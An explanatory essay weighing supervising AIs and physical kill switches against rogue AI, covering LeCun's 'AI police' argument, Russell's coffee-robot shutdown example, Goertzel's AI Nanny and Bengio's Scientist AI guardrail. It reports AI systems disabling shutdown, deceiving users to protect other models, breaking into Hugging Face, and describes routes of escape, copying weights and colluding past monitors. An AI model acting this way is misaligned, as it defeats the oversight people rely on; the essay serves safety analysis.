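# Could a more capable AI or a physical kill switch stop a rogue AI?

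## A supervising AI and a physical kill switch: what each would have to do

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot easily correct. It need not be conscious or hostile. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes badly specified objectives among the ordinary ways a system can become dangerous. The trouble could range from a nuisance on one company's servers to the worldwide emergency that Vermeer (2025) considers in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND.

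People often propose two safeguards against a rogue AI. One is a supervising AI, meant to watch, block or disable another AI system. The other is a kill switch, which can mean any way of stopping an AI system quickly, though most people picture a switch on a wall that the AI cannot reach. How well either would work depends a good deal on what an AI system physically is and where it is running.

### What there is to switch off

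An AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights. A developer trains the model by running huge quantities of data through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can then run the model. Running it to produce answers or actions is called inference, and the chips and machine time used for training and inference are called compute.

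People usually use a model as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. An agent is a model that developers have set up to take many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents matter most here because they can do things on other people's computers while their weights stay where they are.

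An AI runs on ordinary equipment. Its weights are stored on a disk, chips load them and do the arithmetic, the chips need electricity, and a network carries the results out of the building. Cutting the power immediately stops the copy running there. If only the network is cut, that copy may go on computing, but it can act outside the building only through the people inside.

Neither measure deletes the model. Its file is still on the disk after a power cut, and the model will run again when someone restores the power. Any copy on a machine elsewhere is unaffected. Cutting the power is enough to stop one running copy, but getting rid of a model means finding every copy of a file that is easy to duplicate. The makers of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, can no longer do this once they release it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on such models, states that nobody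 can recall them.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies two advantages for defenders: the weights are very large, and a server running a language model has a predictable workload of text and matrix multiplication. A huge file leaving such a server is at least something to look for. Once a copy has got out, however, it is harder to contain. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) notes that running a model takes far less compute than training it, so the sites that could run a given system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it. A government that monitored only the giant training centres would miss these smaller sites.

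### The two proposals at their strongest

The first argument for a supervising AI is that agents act faster, and in far greater volume, than people can read. A supervising AI can read everything an agent writes, at the agent's own pace and at any hour. It can also respond in small steps, such as refusing one action while letting the rest of the work continue. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) argues that policy so far, including export controls on chips and appeals to developers, treats AI too much as a threat to contain, and that the United States should build AI that can fight back. Nouri is concerned with people who use AI maliciously, but the reasoning also applies to an AI that misbehaves on its own.

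The case for the switch is simpler and in one respect stronger. A supervising AI has to beat an opponent that may adapt, whereas the chips an AI runs on stop without power, however intelligent it is. Vermeer made this argument to Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026. If a company controls the servers, Vermeer said, cutting their power or their network connection may be enough. At a local level, where "you literally unplug a cable", such a switch is "probably technically trivial".

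### What a "larger" AI might mean

People who trust a supervising AI to stop a rogue AI often say the supervisor would be bigger or more powerful. That could mean at least three things, and an argument for one does not support the others.

The supervising AI could be more capable than the rogue AI, meaning better at planning, computer security and detecting deception. This is plausible when the rogue AI is an old or small model. It doesn't work for the most capable AI, which is the system people worry about most, because no more capable AI exists to supervise it. A more capable supervisor would also be more dangerous than the AI it supervises if it went wrong itself.

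"More capable" could mean having more compute. A defender can run many copies of a modest model at once, or let each copy work longer on a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent progress in AI to letting models process information for longer. Vermeer sees compute as a possible key advantage for the defence, because an escaped AI would have to find computing power on machines it had broken into, while the AI pursuing it could use whole data centres. Vermeer acknowledges that this argument assumes capability increases with compute. It also assumes that the rogue AI has already escaped its developer's data centre. If it is still running there, it may have access to excellent chips.

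"More capable" could also mean specialised in defence. A virus scanner catches many viruses without being cleverer than the people who wrote them. Vermeer uses the term "tool AI" for narrow models whose designers have removed or restricted their ability to act on their own. Such a tool is easier to trust than a general agent, but it is more likely to fail against attacks its makers did not anticipate.

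### What disconnection adds to a switch

Most of what is now called a kill switch is software. In *AI Kill Switches* (2026), Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, trace the idea to industrial safety, where automatic systems halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. For AI, they describe possible switches at many levels, from individual chips to data centres, software and networks. Each level has a different owner, who may not be the AI's developer. Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill also uses the term loosely. According to the broadcaster DW, the company would disable or throttle technical processes rather than throw a physical switch.

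A software switch is vulnerable because it is a program, the AI is very good with programs, and the two may be on the same network. Fortune (2026) reported on an experiment in which researchers gave AI models a simple task, and the models disabled shutdown and deceived their users to preserve other models.

An AI cannot use a computer to tamper with a physically separate switch that a person operates by hand and that has no network connection. For some failures, such a switch would be enough.

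An air-gapped kill switch still depends on people deciding to use it. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, or feed them falsified monitoring data so that nobody concludes that anything is wrong. The switch also wouldn't stop copies of the system in other buildings.

A kill switch that only a person can operate is as slow as that person. A supervising AI could operate it faster, but the switch would then be connected to a computer and no longer separate. One proposal tries to avoid this trade-off by making chips stop by default. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip might need a keep-alive message each minute and stop without it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed a related idea, chips that run only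 with a valid operating licence, as Axios recalled in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Unlike a chip controlled by a wall switch, a chip of this kind stops even when nobody knows where it is. But it depends on a signal that an AI must not be able to forge, and it does nothing about existing chips that lack the mechanism.

### What a supervising AI needs

A supervising AI has to be aligned, meaning that it pursues what its makers intend, but it is built with much the same methods as the AI it supervises. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, cites two findings that show why such a supervisor might fail. Motwani and others showed that AI agents can collude through signals hidden from an overseer. Panickssery and others found that a language model acting as a judge recognises its own outputs and scores them more favourably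 than those of other models. The proposal recommends running the supervisor on a different model from the agent, which reduces both problems but doesn't fix flaws the two models share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the checking of AI supervisors as a research priority because developers are already automating oversight inside their own companies, though its reliability hasn't been proven.

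A supervising AI has to be capable enough to handle an opponent that adapts. It needs to detect bad behaviour and to stop it, which are separate skills. For an AI that hunts a rogue across other machines, Vermeer lists three minimum requirements: it must be able to get onto those machines and stay there, be strong enough to disrupt or remove the rogue AI, and remain aligned or under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two may be incompatible, since a tightly constrained AI might lose to an unconstrained one. If so, the proposal may fail in the hardest cases, even if it works in easier ones.

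A supervising AI has to act in time and have the power to intervene. The two are linked, because a supervisor that can only raise an alarm depends on how fast someone responds. Axios reported in September 2026 that an AI monitor at OpenAI alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and that staff are to pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI's stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. A supervisor with more power to intervene can act faster, but it can also do more harm if it is mistaken or disloyal. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a sensible middle course, in which the supervisor may demand further approval or narrow an agent's authority but may never widen it. An error then results in lost work, which may still be serious if the agent runs something important.

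### What a switch needs

Someone has to notice the danger, but testing may miss behaviour that appears only in real use, and a system that hides its activity will not trip the alarms its operators thought to set. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI smarter than people would have every reason to conceal its plans until it had code running elsewhere. This argument concerns future systems and assumes a good deal about them, but late detection is also a problem with much less capable systems.

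Someone then has to decide to shut the system down. According to the same page, companies find it hard to turn off their revenue and have explained away earlier warning signs. Vermeer, who is far more confident about the cable, agrees about the incentives and doubts that a company would use a switch "even in a simple case where it's trivial to build one". Hospitals, banks or power companies may by then depend on the system, so stopping it could also cause harm. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to shut a system down but lose the practical ability because it has nothing to replace the system with. Fallbacks that staff have rehearsed make the decision easier.

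Someone also has to find every copy of the AI and cut their power completely. Data centres have backup power, so disconnecting the building from the grid may have no effect for some time. Shutting down the AI does not undo what it has already started, such as a payment or an instruction that another program has accepted.

The two lists suggest that the safeguards are less like rivals than they first appear, because a switch cannot notice that an AI has gone rogue, and noticing might be what a supervising AI does best.

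### One known site, several known sites, or spread

Where the copies run matters more than almost anything else about a case.

The easiest case is an AI that runs at one known site. A supervising AI can sit between the agent and the outside world and see everything that passes, backed by the operator's full authority. A kill switch has to cover only one building, and a single decision is enough to use it. Even researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about controlling AI, call shutdown relatively straightforward technically when the AI is confined to data centres (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*).

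A system may also run at several known sites, as large commercial services commonly do. The engineering at each site is no harder, but the sites have to be shut down at nearly the same time, because any site still running can continue the work and perhaps restart the others. The sites may belong to different companies under different governments. Feldgoise and colleagues write that officials would have to work out where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) places automated kill switches at individual facilities and leaves national governments the power to order shutdowns across whole sectors. A supervising AI has the same problem, because it has authority only where an owner has installed it.

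In the last situation, copies of the AI have spread to machines that the operators do not control or cannot list. Operators could work through a complete list of a thousand copies, but a single copy that nobody knows about is enough to defeat the switch. Barnett and colleagues doubt that shutting down an AI on large numbers of personal computers is technically feasible, and think that tracking it down could be "effectively impossible". A supervising AI also loses its privileged position, because it must now find the rogue AI on strangers' machines, which it has no permission to access. The outcome then depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with defending when both sides have equal skill and resources.

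An AI may be at one site when the first alarm sounds and spread to others while people are still deciding what to do. Colgan and colleagues caution that all their findings on power cuts are subject to this limit. If a system can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

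## Yann LeCun's argument that good AI will defeat bad AI

The best-known reason to expect a supervising AI to win a roughly equal fight against a rogue AI comes from Yann LeCun. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. He thinks people exaggerate the danger of rogue AI, and that if a dangerous one did appear, better AI would beat it.

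### From a joke to an AI police force

*Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes an early version of the argument from a Facebook post that LeCun had labelled as not really serious. LeCun wrote that if somebody built a malevolent artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's, the answer would be a narrow AI whose only purpose is to destroy it. Given the same computing resources, the narrow AI would put all of them into that one job, while the AGI would have to spend some of its own on taking over the world. Muehlhauser accepted that LeCun wasn't being serious and did not respond to this part.

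LeCun made the claim again in September 2019, without the label, in a debate on Facebook. He had posted an article, written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, which argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, and several AI researchers argued with him in the comments. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered a small mathematical example. A robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch it off first, with probability *p*, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The robot succeeds with probability 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone, and with certainty if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore the better policy for any *p* above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a wish to survive.

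LeCun replied with a list of what he called escalating solutions. He argued that a robot that has delivered the coffee has no further reason to protect itself. Only very stupid designers would leave safeguards out of its objective, he said, and only incompetent ones would leave themselves no way to add more later. He added that any machine, however intelligent, is open to physical attack, which is close to the case for a kill switch. His last solution, in case the safeguards failed, was a second machine designed solely to neutralise the first. LeCun wrote that, with about as much computing power as its opponent, the second machine "will win every time", because a specialised machine always defeats a general one. He later compared such machines to police, with jurisdiction over AI systems and not over people.

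By 2024 LeCun was describing the defending AI as smarter than its opponent, no longer just more specialised. He told TIME that January that badly behaved AI would meet "smarter, good AIs taking them down". In March he predicted "my smart AI police against your rogue AI", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He argued that progress would be gradual, so no single machine would leap far ahead. Many groups would build AI, and some would make it controllable. He also said that discoveries spread fast, and gave the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, which other researchers reproduced within three months. And an AI that tried to manipulate people would have to get past their own AI assistants, which would work like spam filters.

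In 2026 LeCun has mostly argued that the danger is remote and avoidable. Brown University (2026) quotes him as expecting, at the very best, to be "on a good path" to human-level intelligence within five years. In a conversation published by LeCun and Manyika (2026), he says that nobody has a monopoly on good ideas and that a small team working in secret could not solve such a hard problem. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he called that year's rogue AI incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, "totally preventable". He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers test AI. Park Ji-eun (2026), in *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"*, reports that he told an audience in Seoul on 12 October that an AI takeover was science fiction and that gradual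 progress ruled out the sudden arrival of an all-powerful AI.

LeCun's recent statements are hard to reconcile with his older ones. In 2019 he compared an AI without safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to build one. In 2026 he complained that leading laboratories had built poor safeguards, and that many of them lack a basic understanding of computer security. He may well be right, but the same laboratories would presumably build the AI police.

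### What the argument needs

LeCun has made his case in posts and interviews, so some of its steps are implicit. To conclude that a good AI will defeat a rogue one, he needs all of the following:

1. The defending AI is aligned.
2. It is at least as able as the rogue AI, or better equipped.
3. Defence is not much harder than attack.
4. The defending AI acts in time.
5. It does not side with the rogue AI.

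LeCun argues at length that the defending AI will be capable enough. He says much less about whether attack is easier than defence, the point on which Bengio thinks the argument is weakest.

### Can people trust the defender?

In the 2019 exchange, Zador proposed "protector robots", at least as well armed as the robot fetching coffee and built solely to stop other robots killing people. Adding them changes Russell's calculation. If the protectors would defeat the coffee robot with probability *q* after it pressed the button, pressing it would benefit the robot only when *q* is smaller than *p*. Protectors could therefore prevent harm by deterring the robot, without having to fight it. Russell called the idea "frankly terrifying". Bengio, trying to summarise both sides, took him to mean that the protectors might leave everyone worse off, because they would be armed and could themselves be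 misaligned.

Russell's example also applies to the protector. An AI rewarded only for neutralising rogue AIs can't neutralise them if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. LeCun's reply about the coffee doesn't help here, because the task of guarding against rogue AIs has no end.

His better reply is that people can correct machines more easily than they can correct each other, because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly, while laws and education shape human behaviour from outside. He said that Facebook, for example, stopped maximising clicks once it saw the side effects. Russell thought the same example proved his own point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. On the podcast, LeCun compared correcting AI to the work of jet engineers, who made their engines reliable through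 decades of small corrections. That approach is reasonable for faults that show up early and do limited damage, but it is less reassuring for an AI with the power to disable other systems, because its faults might first appear in an emergency.

LeCun also suggested using AI to keep AI aligned. He wrote that if people can build systems clever enough to foil human attempts to set their objectives, they can build equally powerful systems to set those objectives. He compared the supervising system to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which pairs two neural networks. The generator produces outputs such as fake photographs, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio, who helped invent the method, answered that learned judges like the discriminator tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning while the generator keeps improving against it, the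 generator ends up producing the same output over and over. A supervising AI that stays the same while the AI it watches keeps adapting could have a similar weakness.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio accepts that AI could help to defend against rogue AI, but adds that "we probably need safe and aligned AI in the first place". The AI police therefore can't replace work on alignment, because they depend on it. LeCun's argument still isn't circular, since one careful developer might succeed at alignment where a careless one had failed, and the careful developer's AI could then deal with the other's.

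A defender that starts out aligned might still end up helping the rogue AI. The rogue could deceive it, or break into the computer it runs on and alter its instructions. The defender might also protect the rogue without being asked, as models did for one another in the experiment that Fortune reported. Running the defender on a different model from the AI it supervises, as *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends, would reduce this danger, so LeCun's support for a variety of AI systems strengthens his argument here.

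### Is it strong enough?

Specialised machines don't always beat general ones. LeCun's examples in 2016 included chess, where a $30 toy could beat most people. But chess has fixed rules, and both players have to stay at the board. A rogue AI can move to another computer or persuade a person to help it. An AI built to stop it would have to understand software, networks and people, so it wouldn't be very specialised. Specialisation probably helps with well-defined parts of the job, such as recognising a known program.

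LeCun is also confident because he expects good developers to stay ahead. He told TIME that opening up AI as widely as possible would speed progress, so that "the bad guys always trail behind". But he also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that any breakthrough spreads very quickly. If so, it reaches the bad guys too, which is a good reason to think that nobody, including good developers, will get far ahead. *Only a good guy with an AI can stop a bad guy* (O'Malley, 2026) also favors using AI to fight AI, and it starts from the same rapid spread, noting that Chinese AI has consistently been only months behind American AI.

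LeCun might answer that current AI isn't clever enough for any of this to matter. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, which *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes, he said that large language models mostly store knowledge and repeat it. He made an exception for mathematics and coding, where he thinks they can invent new things "a little bit". Coding is an awkward exception here, because it is the skill an AI would use to break into computers or defend them.

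### Attack and defence

TIME's interviewer asked LeCun what would happen if attack were easier than defence. He answered that the AI of the day gave no real help to people who wanted to make biological weapons, and that society should stay ahead by progressing. His first point was about the models of January 2024, and in his second he didn't say what would happen if being ahead wasn't enough.

Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), responds to an argument similar to LeCun's, that good AIs would win because there are more good people than bad. He doubts that an owner's good intentions guarantee that the AI will behave well. He also thinks a minority of rogue AIs might win, because they could choose a form of attack that favours the attacker. His main example is a biological weapon, which an attacker could develop in secret and release all at once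 while defenders were still looking for a cure. People have mostly refrained from using such weapons because they might become victims too, but an AI would not have that reason to hold back.

Good AIs could therefore outnumber bad ones and still fail to prevent enormous harm if one successful attack can cause it. But the example is extreme, and we can learn little from it about computer break-ins, where defenders can repair the damage and often get a second chance.

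LeCun's argument also requires the defending AI to do two different jobs. It has to defend hospitals, banks and everyone else from the rogue AI, and it has to attack the rogue by finding and destroying it. If attack is generally easier than defence, the rogue is easier to destroy but the hospitals are harder to protect. If defence is easier, the reverse is true. In his 2016 post, LeCun assumes that the AI hunting the rogue has the advantage, but in his spam filter example he assumes that the defender does. Both could be true, but he would need to explain why.

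Whether the hunter wins depends on how much more compute it takes to search than to hide. Suppose the rogue and the hunter have 100 units of compute each, and the rogue spends 40 on protecting itself by hiding and 60 on its other aims. The hunter has 100 units against 40, which is the advantage LeCun had in mind. But if every unit spent on hiding takes three units of searching to overcome, the hunter needs 120 and loses. The claim that the hunter wins "every time" is therefore too strong, even when both sides have equal compute.

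### Will it act in time?

LeCun expects a long contest in which every advance meets a countermeasure, which he called "a cat and mouse game" on the podcast. That is a plausible description of past contests, but somebody usually suffers the attack before anyone has the countermeasure. Even three months, which was impressively fast for reproducing AlphaGo, would be a very long time to wait for protection against an AI that was already breaking into computers.

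A supervising AI that is already running when the trouble starts can respond much faster, and LeCun's spam filter is meant to be one. It would work best against familiar attacks. Bengio worries more about a sudden change, in which somebody finds a better algorithm, runs it on the huge amounts of compute already available, and gets an AI far more capable than any other. The developer would then have "something like dynamite in their hands", he writes in the FAQ, and existing defenders might be unable to stop it. LeCun thinks progress doesn't happen this way. Bengio agrees that a large and varied group of safe AIs of comparable intelligence should help against a rogue, so much of their disagreement is about whether such a sudden jump is likely.

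### The best case for LeCun's side

LeCun doesn't really need the claim that specialists always win. Defenders have more practical advantages, at least to begin with.

There would be more defending AIs. If each has a 60% chance of stopping a given attack and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of three stops it is about 94%. Their failures would not be fully independent, since the defenders might share training data or overlook the same weakness, and a form of attack that is hard to stop is hard for all of them. Still, several different defenders are clearly better than one.

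They would also probably have more compute than an escaped AI, as Vermeer argued. In the calculation above, a hunter with 1,000 units instead of 100 would win comfortably even at three to one. LeCun assumed that the two sides would have equal compute, so this advantage strengthens his case.

Defenders would also have legal access to the infrastructure. The owner of a network can install a supervising AI on every machine, cancel passwords, repair faulty software and disconnect anything suspicious, while a rogue AI has to work without being noticed. Some of these advantages don't require a clever AI. In *ThreatLocker CEO*, Alspach (2026) interviewed Danny Jenkins, who runs a security company and called the idea of fighting AI with AI "complete garbage". Jenkins prefers rules that block every program and action an owner hasn't approved, though he accepts that AI helps people investigate suspicious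 activity much faster. He has a commercial interest in the debate, but his advice fits LeCun's own complaint about leaky sandboxes.

All this makes LeCun's prediction quite plausible for an AI on its operator's own network. It becomes less plausible once copies spread beyond that network, because the defenders then lose much of their legal access. Vermeer's specialised hunting AI is meant for that situation.

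The police comparison has a similar limit. TIME's interviewer objected that police have a monopoly on the use of force, which they would not have if anyone could download powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons, and agreed that guns were a serious danger to life. Societies can live with well-armed criminals as long as no single crime is catastrophic, so how reassuring the comparison is depends on whether a single act by a rogue AI could be.

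Bengio's FAQ gives a way to work out how reliable the defence would have to be. *P*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI. If that happens, *P*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that somebody tells such an AI to do something catastrophic, and *P*<sub>C</sub> is the probability that somebody's instructions make it dangerously misaligned. *P*<sub>D</sub> is the probability that existing defences then prevent a catastrophe. The overall risk is roughly

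*P*<sub>A</sub> × (1 − (1 − *P*<sub>B</sub>)(1 − *P*<sub>C</sub>)) × (1 − *P*<sub>D</sub>).

LeCun in effect expects AI police to bring *P*<sub>D</sub> close to 1. If, for illustration, each of the other three probabilities is one half, a defence that works nine times in ten leaves a risk of nearly 4%, and one that works 99 times in 100 leaves about 0.4%. Bengio suggested in 2019 that LeCun and Zador might disagree with Russell partly because they would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and he would not.

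### When the most capable AI is the one that misbehaves

If the rogue AI is the most capable one there is, somebody would have to build a more capable one to watch it. That AI would then need a supervisor of its own, and however many AIs are in the chain, the one at the top has nothing more capable above it. In practice, a company that has put its best methods and most of its chips into one model also can't easily produce a stronger one when the first goes wrong.

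People could supervise the AI at the top, but they may not be able to judge the work of a system much more capable than they are. A somewhat weaker AI might be a good enough supervisor if it can see everything the stronger one does, has more time to check it, and can veto any action. Checking work is often easier than producing it, though not when someone has carefully hidden its flaws. Some researchers would instead give the top position to an AI without goals of its own, such as Bengio's Scientist AI.

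LeCun's picture also suggests that a group of roughly equal AIs could watch each other, so that no largest one is needed. This seems to be his best answer to the regress, but it works only as long as no AI gets far ahead and they report each other. Having more AIs doesn't help if they cover for one another.

### The cost of checking a supervisor first

A sensible developer would want to test a supervising AI for a while before giving it much power. Other models would keep improving during that time, so the supervisor would become less capable relative to them.

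The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Suppose a supervisor matches the best model when its training ends, and then spends six months in testing. At that rate, it would start work about 7 points behind the best model. After a year in service, it would be about 21 points behind. With only one month of testing, it would start about 1 point behind, but its developer would know much less about it.

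This calculation is simplified, and it assumes that the rogue is the newest model. If developers tested every model for six months before using it, the supervisor would be as capable as the other models in use and behind only those still in testing. It might also be about as capable as a rogue built on a model from a developer some months behind the leaders.

The index measures general ability, so a seven-point difference may matter little for catching a misbehaving AI. A supervisor trained for that job could be better at it than a newer model with a higher score. The score also doesn't measure how many copies each side can run or what access the supervisor has to the network.

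Progress is also less even than an average of 14 points a year suggests. The supervisor might lose almost no ground for five months and then fall far behind in a day, when somebody releases a much better model. That would be a mild version of the jump Bengio fears.

The six months is an assumption, since nobody knows how long it takes to establish that a supervising AI is trustworthy. Bengio wrote in 2024 that people who dismissed the risks could offer no method for demonstrably controlling even the general-purpose AI of the time. Another six months of testing would mean losing another 7 points, and it might reveal very little if a supervisor can behave well throughout the tests and differently afterwards.

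## Two designs for a guardian AI: Goertzel's AI Nanny and Bengio's Scientist AI

LeCun says little about how his AI police would work. Ben Goertzel and Yoshua Bengio have described guardian AIs in more detail. Goertzel's AI Nanny would have goals and enough power to enforce them anywhere on Earth, while Bengio's Scientist AI would have no goals and would only estimate probabilities.

### The AI Nanny

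Goertzel, an AI researcher, was worried about the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI improves so quickly that people can no longer foresee or control what follows. In a 2011 essay, he wrote that something like it was probably near and that the outcome was "radically uncertain in almost every way". He suggested building a powerful but limited AGI to keep the planet under control while people worked out how to make a Singularity go well.

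Goertzel's 2012 paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* takes up a suggestion by the philosopher David Chalmers that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or human-level AIs will have decided against building anything dramatically smarter. Goertzel presents the Nanny as one way this could happen. It could delay the Singularity until people understood it better, or prevent it forever.

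Summaries of the proposal on the Alignment Forum and in LessWrong's *Nanny AI* list properties that Goertzel thought it should have:

- general intelligence somewhat above the human level
- a connection to a worldwide surveillance network
- control of humanity's robots
- built-in inhibitions against modifying itself
- regard for humanity's "extrapolated desires", roughly what people would want if they knew more
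- readiness to reinterpret its goals when people prompt it
- a mandate to prevent any technology that would hinder it
- a duty to yield control to another AI at a set time

The Nanny's modest intelligence makes some sense. If it stops anyone from building a superintelligence, it never has to fight one, so it could remain the most capable AI without being enormously capable. But it would have to be in place before anybody built something stronger, so its makers would be racing everyone else.

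The most serious objection came from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI, meaning one that reliably acts for humanity's good. People who could solve those problems would have much less need of a Nanny, and building one without solving them would give a misaligned AI a surveillance network and an army of robots. Goertzel's defenders could answer that a temporary job is easier to specify than a good future for everyone. That may be so, but the Nanny's temporary job is "keeping things under control", which covers almost everything people do.

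Some of the listed properties also conflict. A kill switch is a technology that would hinder the Nanny, so its mandate gives it a reason to stop people from building one. Its readiness to reinterpret its goals might help, but the result would then depend heavily on who prompts it. Even a perfectly obedient Nanny would give whoever controlled it power over everyone else, and no rival would be strong enough to correct their mistakes. A narrower system without general intelligence would be easier to control, but it would concentrate power just as much.

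The handover is also awkward, because people would have to develop a trustworthy successor while the Nanny was restricting AI research. Goertzel admits the plan is risky but defends it as a necessary evil, so his case depends on how likely a disaster would be without it.

### An AI that only predicts

Bengio wants a guardian that people could trust because it would have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use Scientist AI for research or to check the actions of AI agents. Bengio founded the non-profit organisation LawZero to build it. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* divides agency into intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI would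 have a lot of intelligence, no goals and very limited means to act.

Its designers hope to achieve this partly by changing the training data. A language model learns to continue text that people wrote, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation from it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes first converting the text into records that separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Measurements, executed computations and proofs could count as facts, while nearly everything else would be recorded as a claim. The trained system, called the Predictor, would then have to explain why people make these claims instead of learning to make them itself.

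*AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation of human drives might explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AIs. Such imitation could affect whether a supervising AI sides with a rogue one.

The other change is to reward the Predictor during training only for matching a fixed dataset, never for what happens after somebody reads its answer. An AI rewarded for the later accuracy of its forecasts would have an incentive to make them come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates this danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and throws the game.

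A Predictor that can estimate the probability of any statement can also estimate the probability that an action will cause harm. That makes it usable as a guard:

1. An agent proposes an action.
2. A separate program, which people can inspect, asks the Predictor how likely harm is if the action goes ahead.
3. The program asks how likely the same harm is if the action doesn't go ahead.
4. If the action raises the risk by more than a chosen amount, the program blocks it.

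The program also treats the Predictor's own answers as actions. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, then a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

The 2026 design measures the increase in a risk's log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk's probability. On this scale, raising a risk from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as raising it from 10% to 53%. The guard is therefore sensitive to small risks that grow many times over, which makes sense when the harm would be catastrophic.

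### When to block an action

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes safety tests before release as spot checks. He would rather have a guard estimate the risk of each action as the agent proposes it.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematics for such a guard in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member has the true theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the others can pull the average below the right member's estimate. If it adopts the highest estimate, it can't underestimate the danger, because that estimate is at least as high as the right member's.

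The trouble is that this gives every crank a veto. The guard therefore gives each theory a weight using Bayes' rule:

weight after the evidence ∝ weight before the evidence × probability of the evidence if the theory is true.

Suppose an agent wants to install a software patch, and the guard has three theories about it.

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch is sound | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
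| The patch has a bug | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.0030 |
| The patch is sabotage | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.0300 |

The products add up to an average risk of about 0.034. A guard that blocks actions with a risk above 0.05 would allow the patch if it used this average. If it used the worst plausible theory instead, it would block the patch, because the risk under the sabotage theory is 0.6.

The designers choose a number, α, that determines whether the guard counts sabotage as plausible. The guard ranks the theories by weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The sabotage theory has a weight of 0.05 out of a total of 1, so the guard keeps it only if α is 0.05 or less. With α at 0.1, the guard would consider only the sound patch and the bug, find a worst case of 0.02, and allow the patch.

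Bengio and colleagues prove that the true chance of harm is no higher than the worst plausible theory's estimate, at every step and with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ × (the true theory's weight before any evidence).

If the true theory started with a weight of 0.1 and the designers wanted 95% confidence, α would have to be below 0.005. Theories with only about half a percent of the weight could then block an action. The designers also don't know the true theory's starting weight, since they don't know which theory is true.

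A simpler rule avoids α. The guard finds the theory with the largest product in the last column and uses that theory's chance of harm. Here it again picks sabotage and blocks the patch. But the proof for this rule assumes that the observations are independent and come from a fixed source, whereas an agent's actions change what it sees next. The proof also shows that some amount of data is enough, but not how much.

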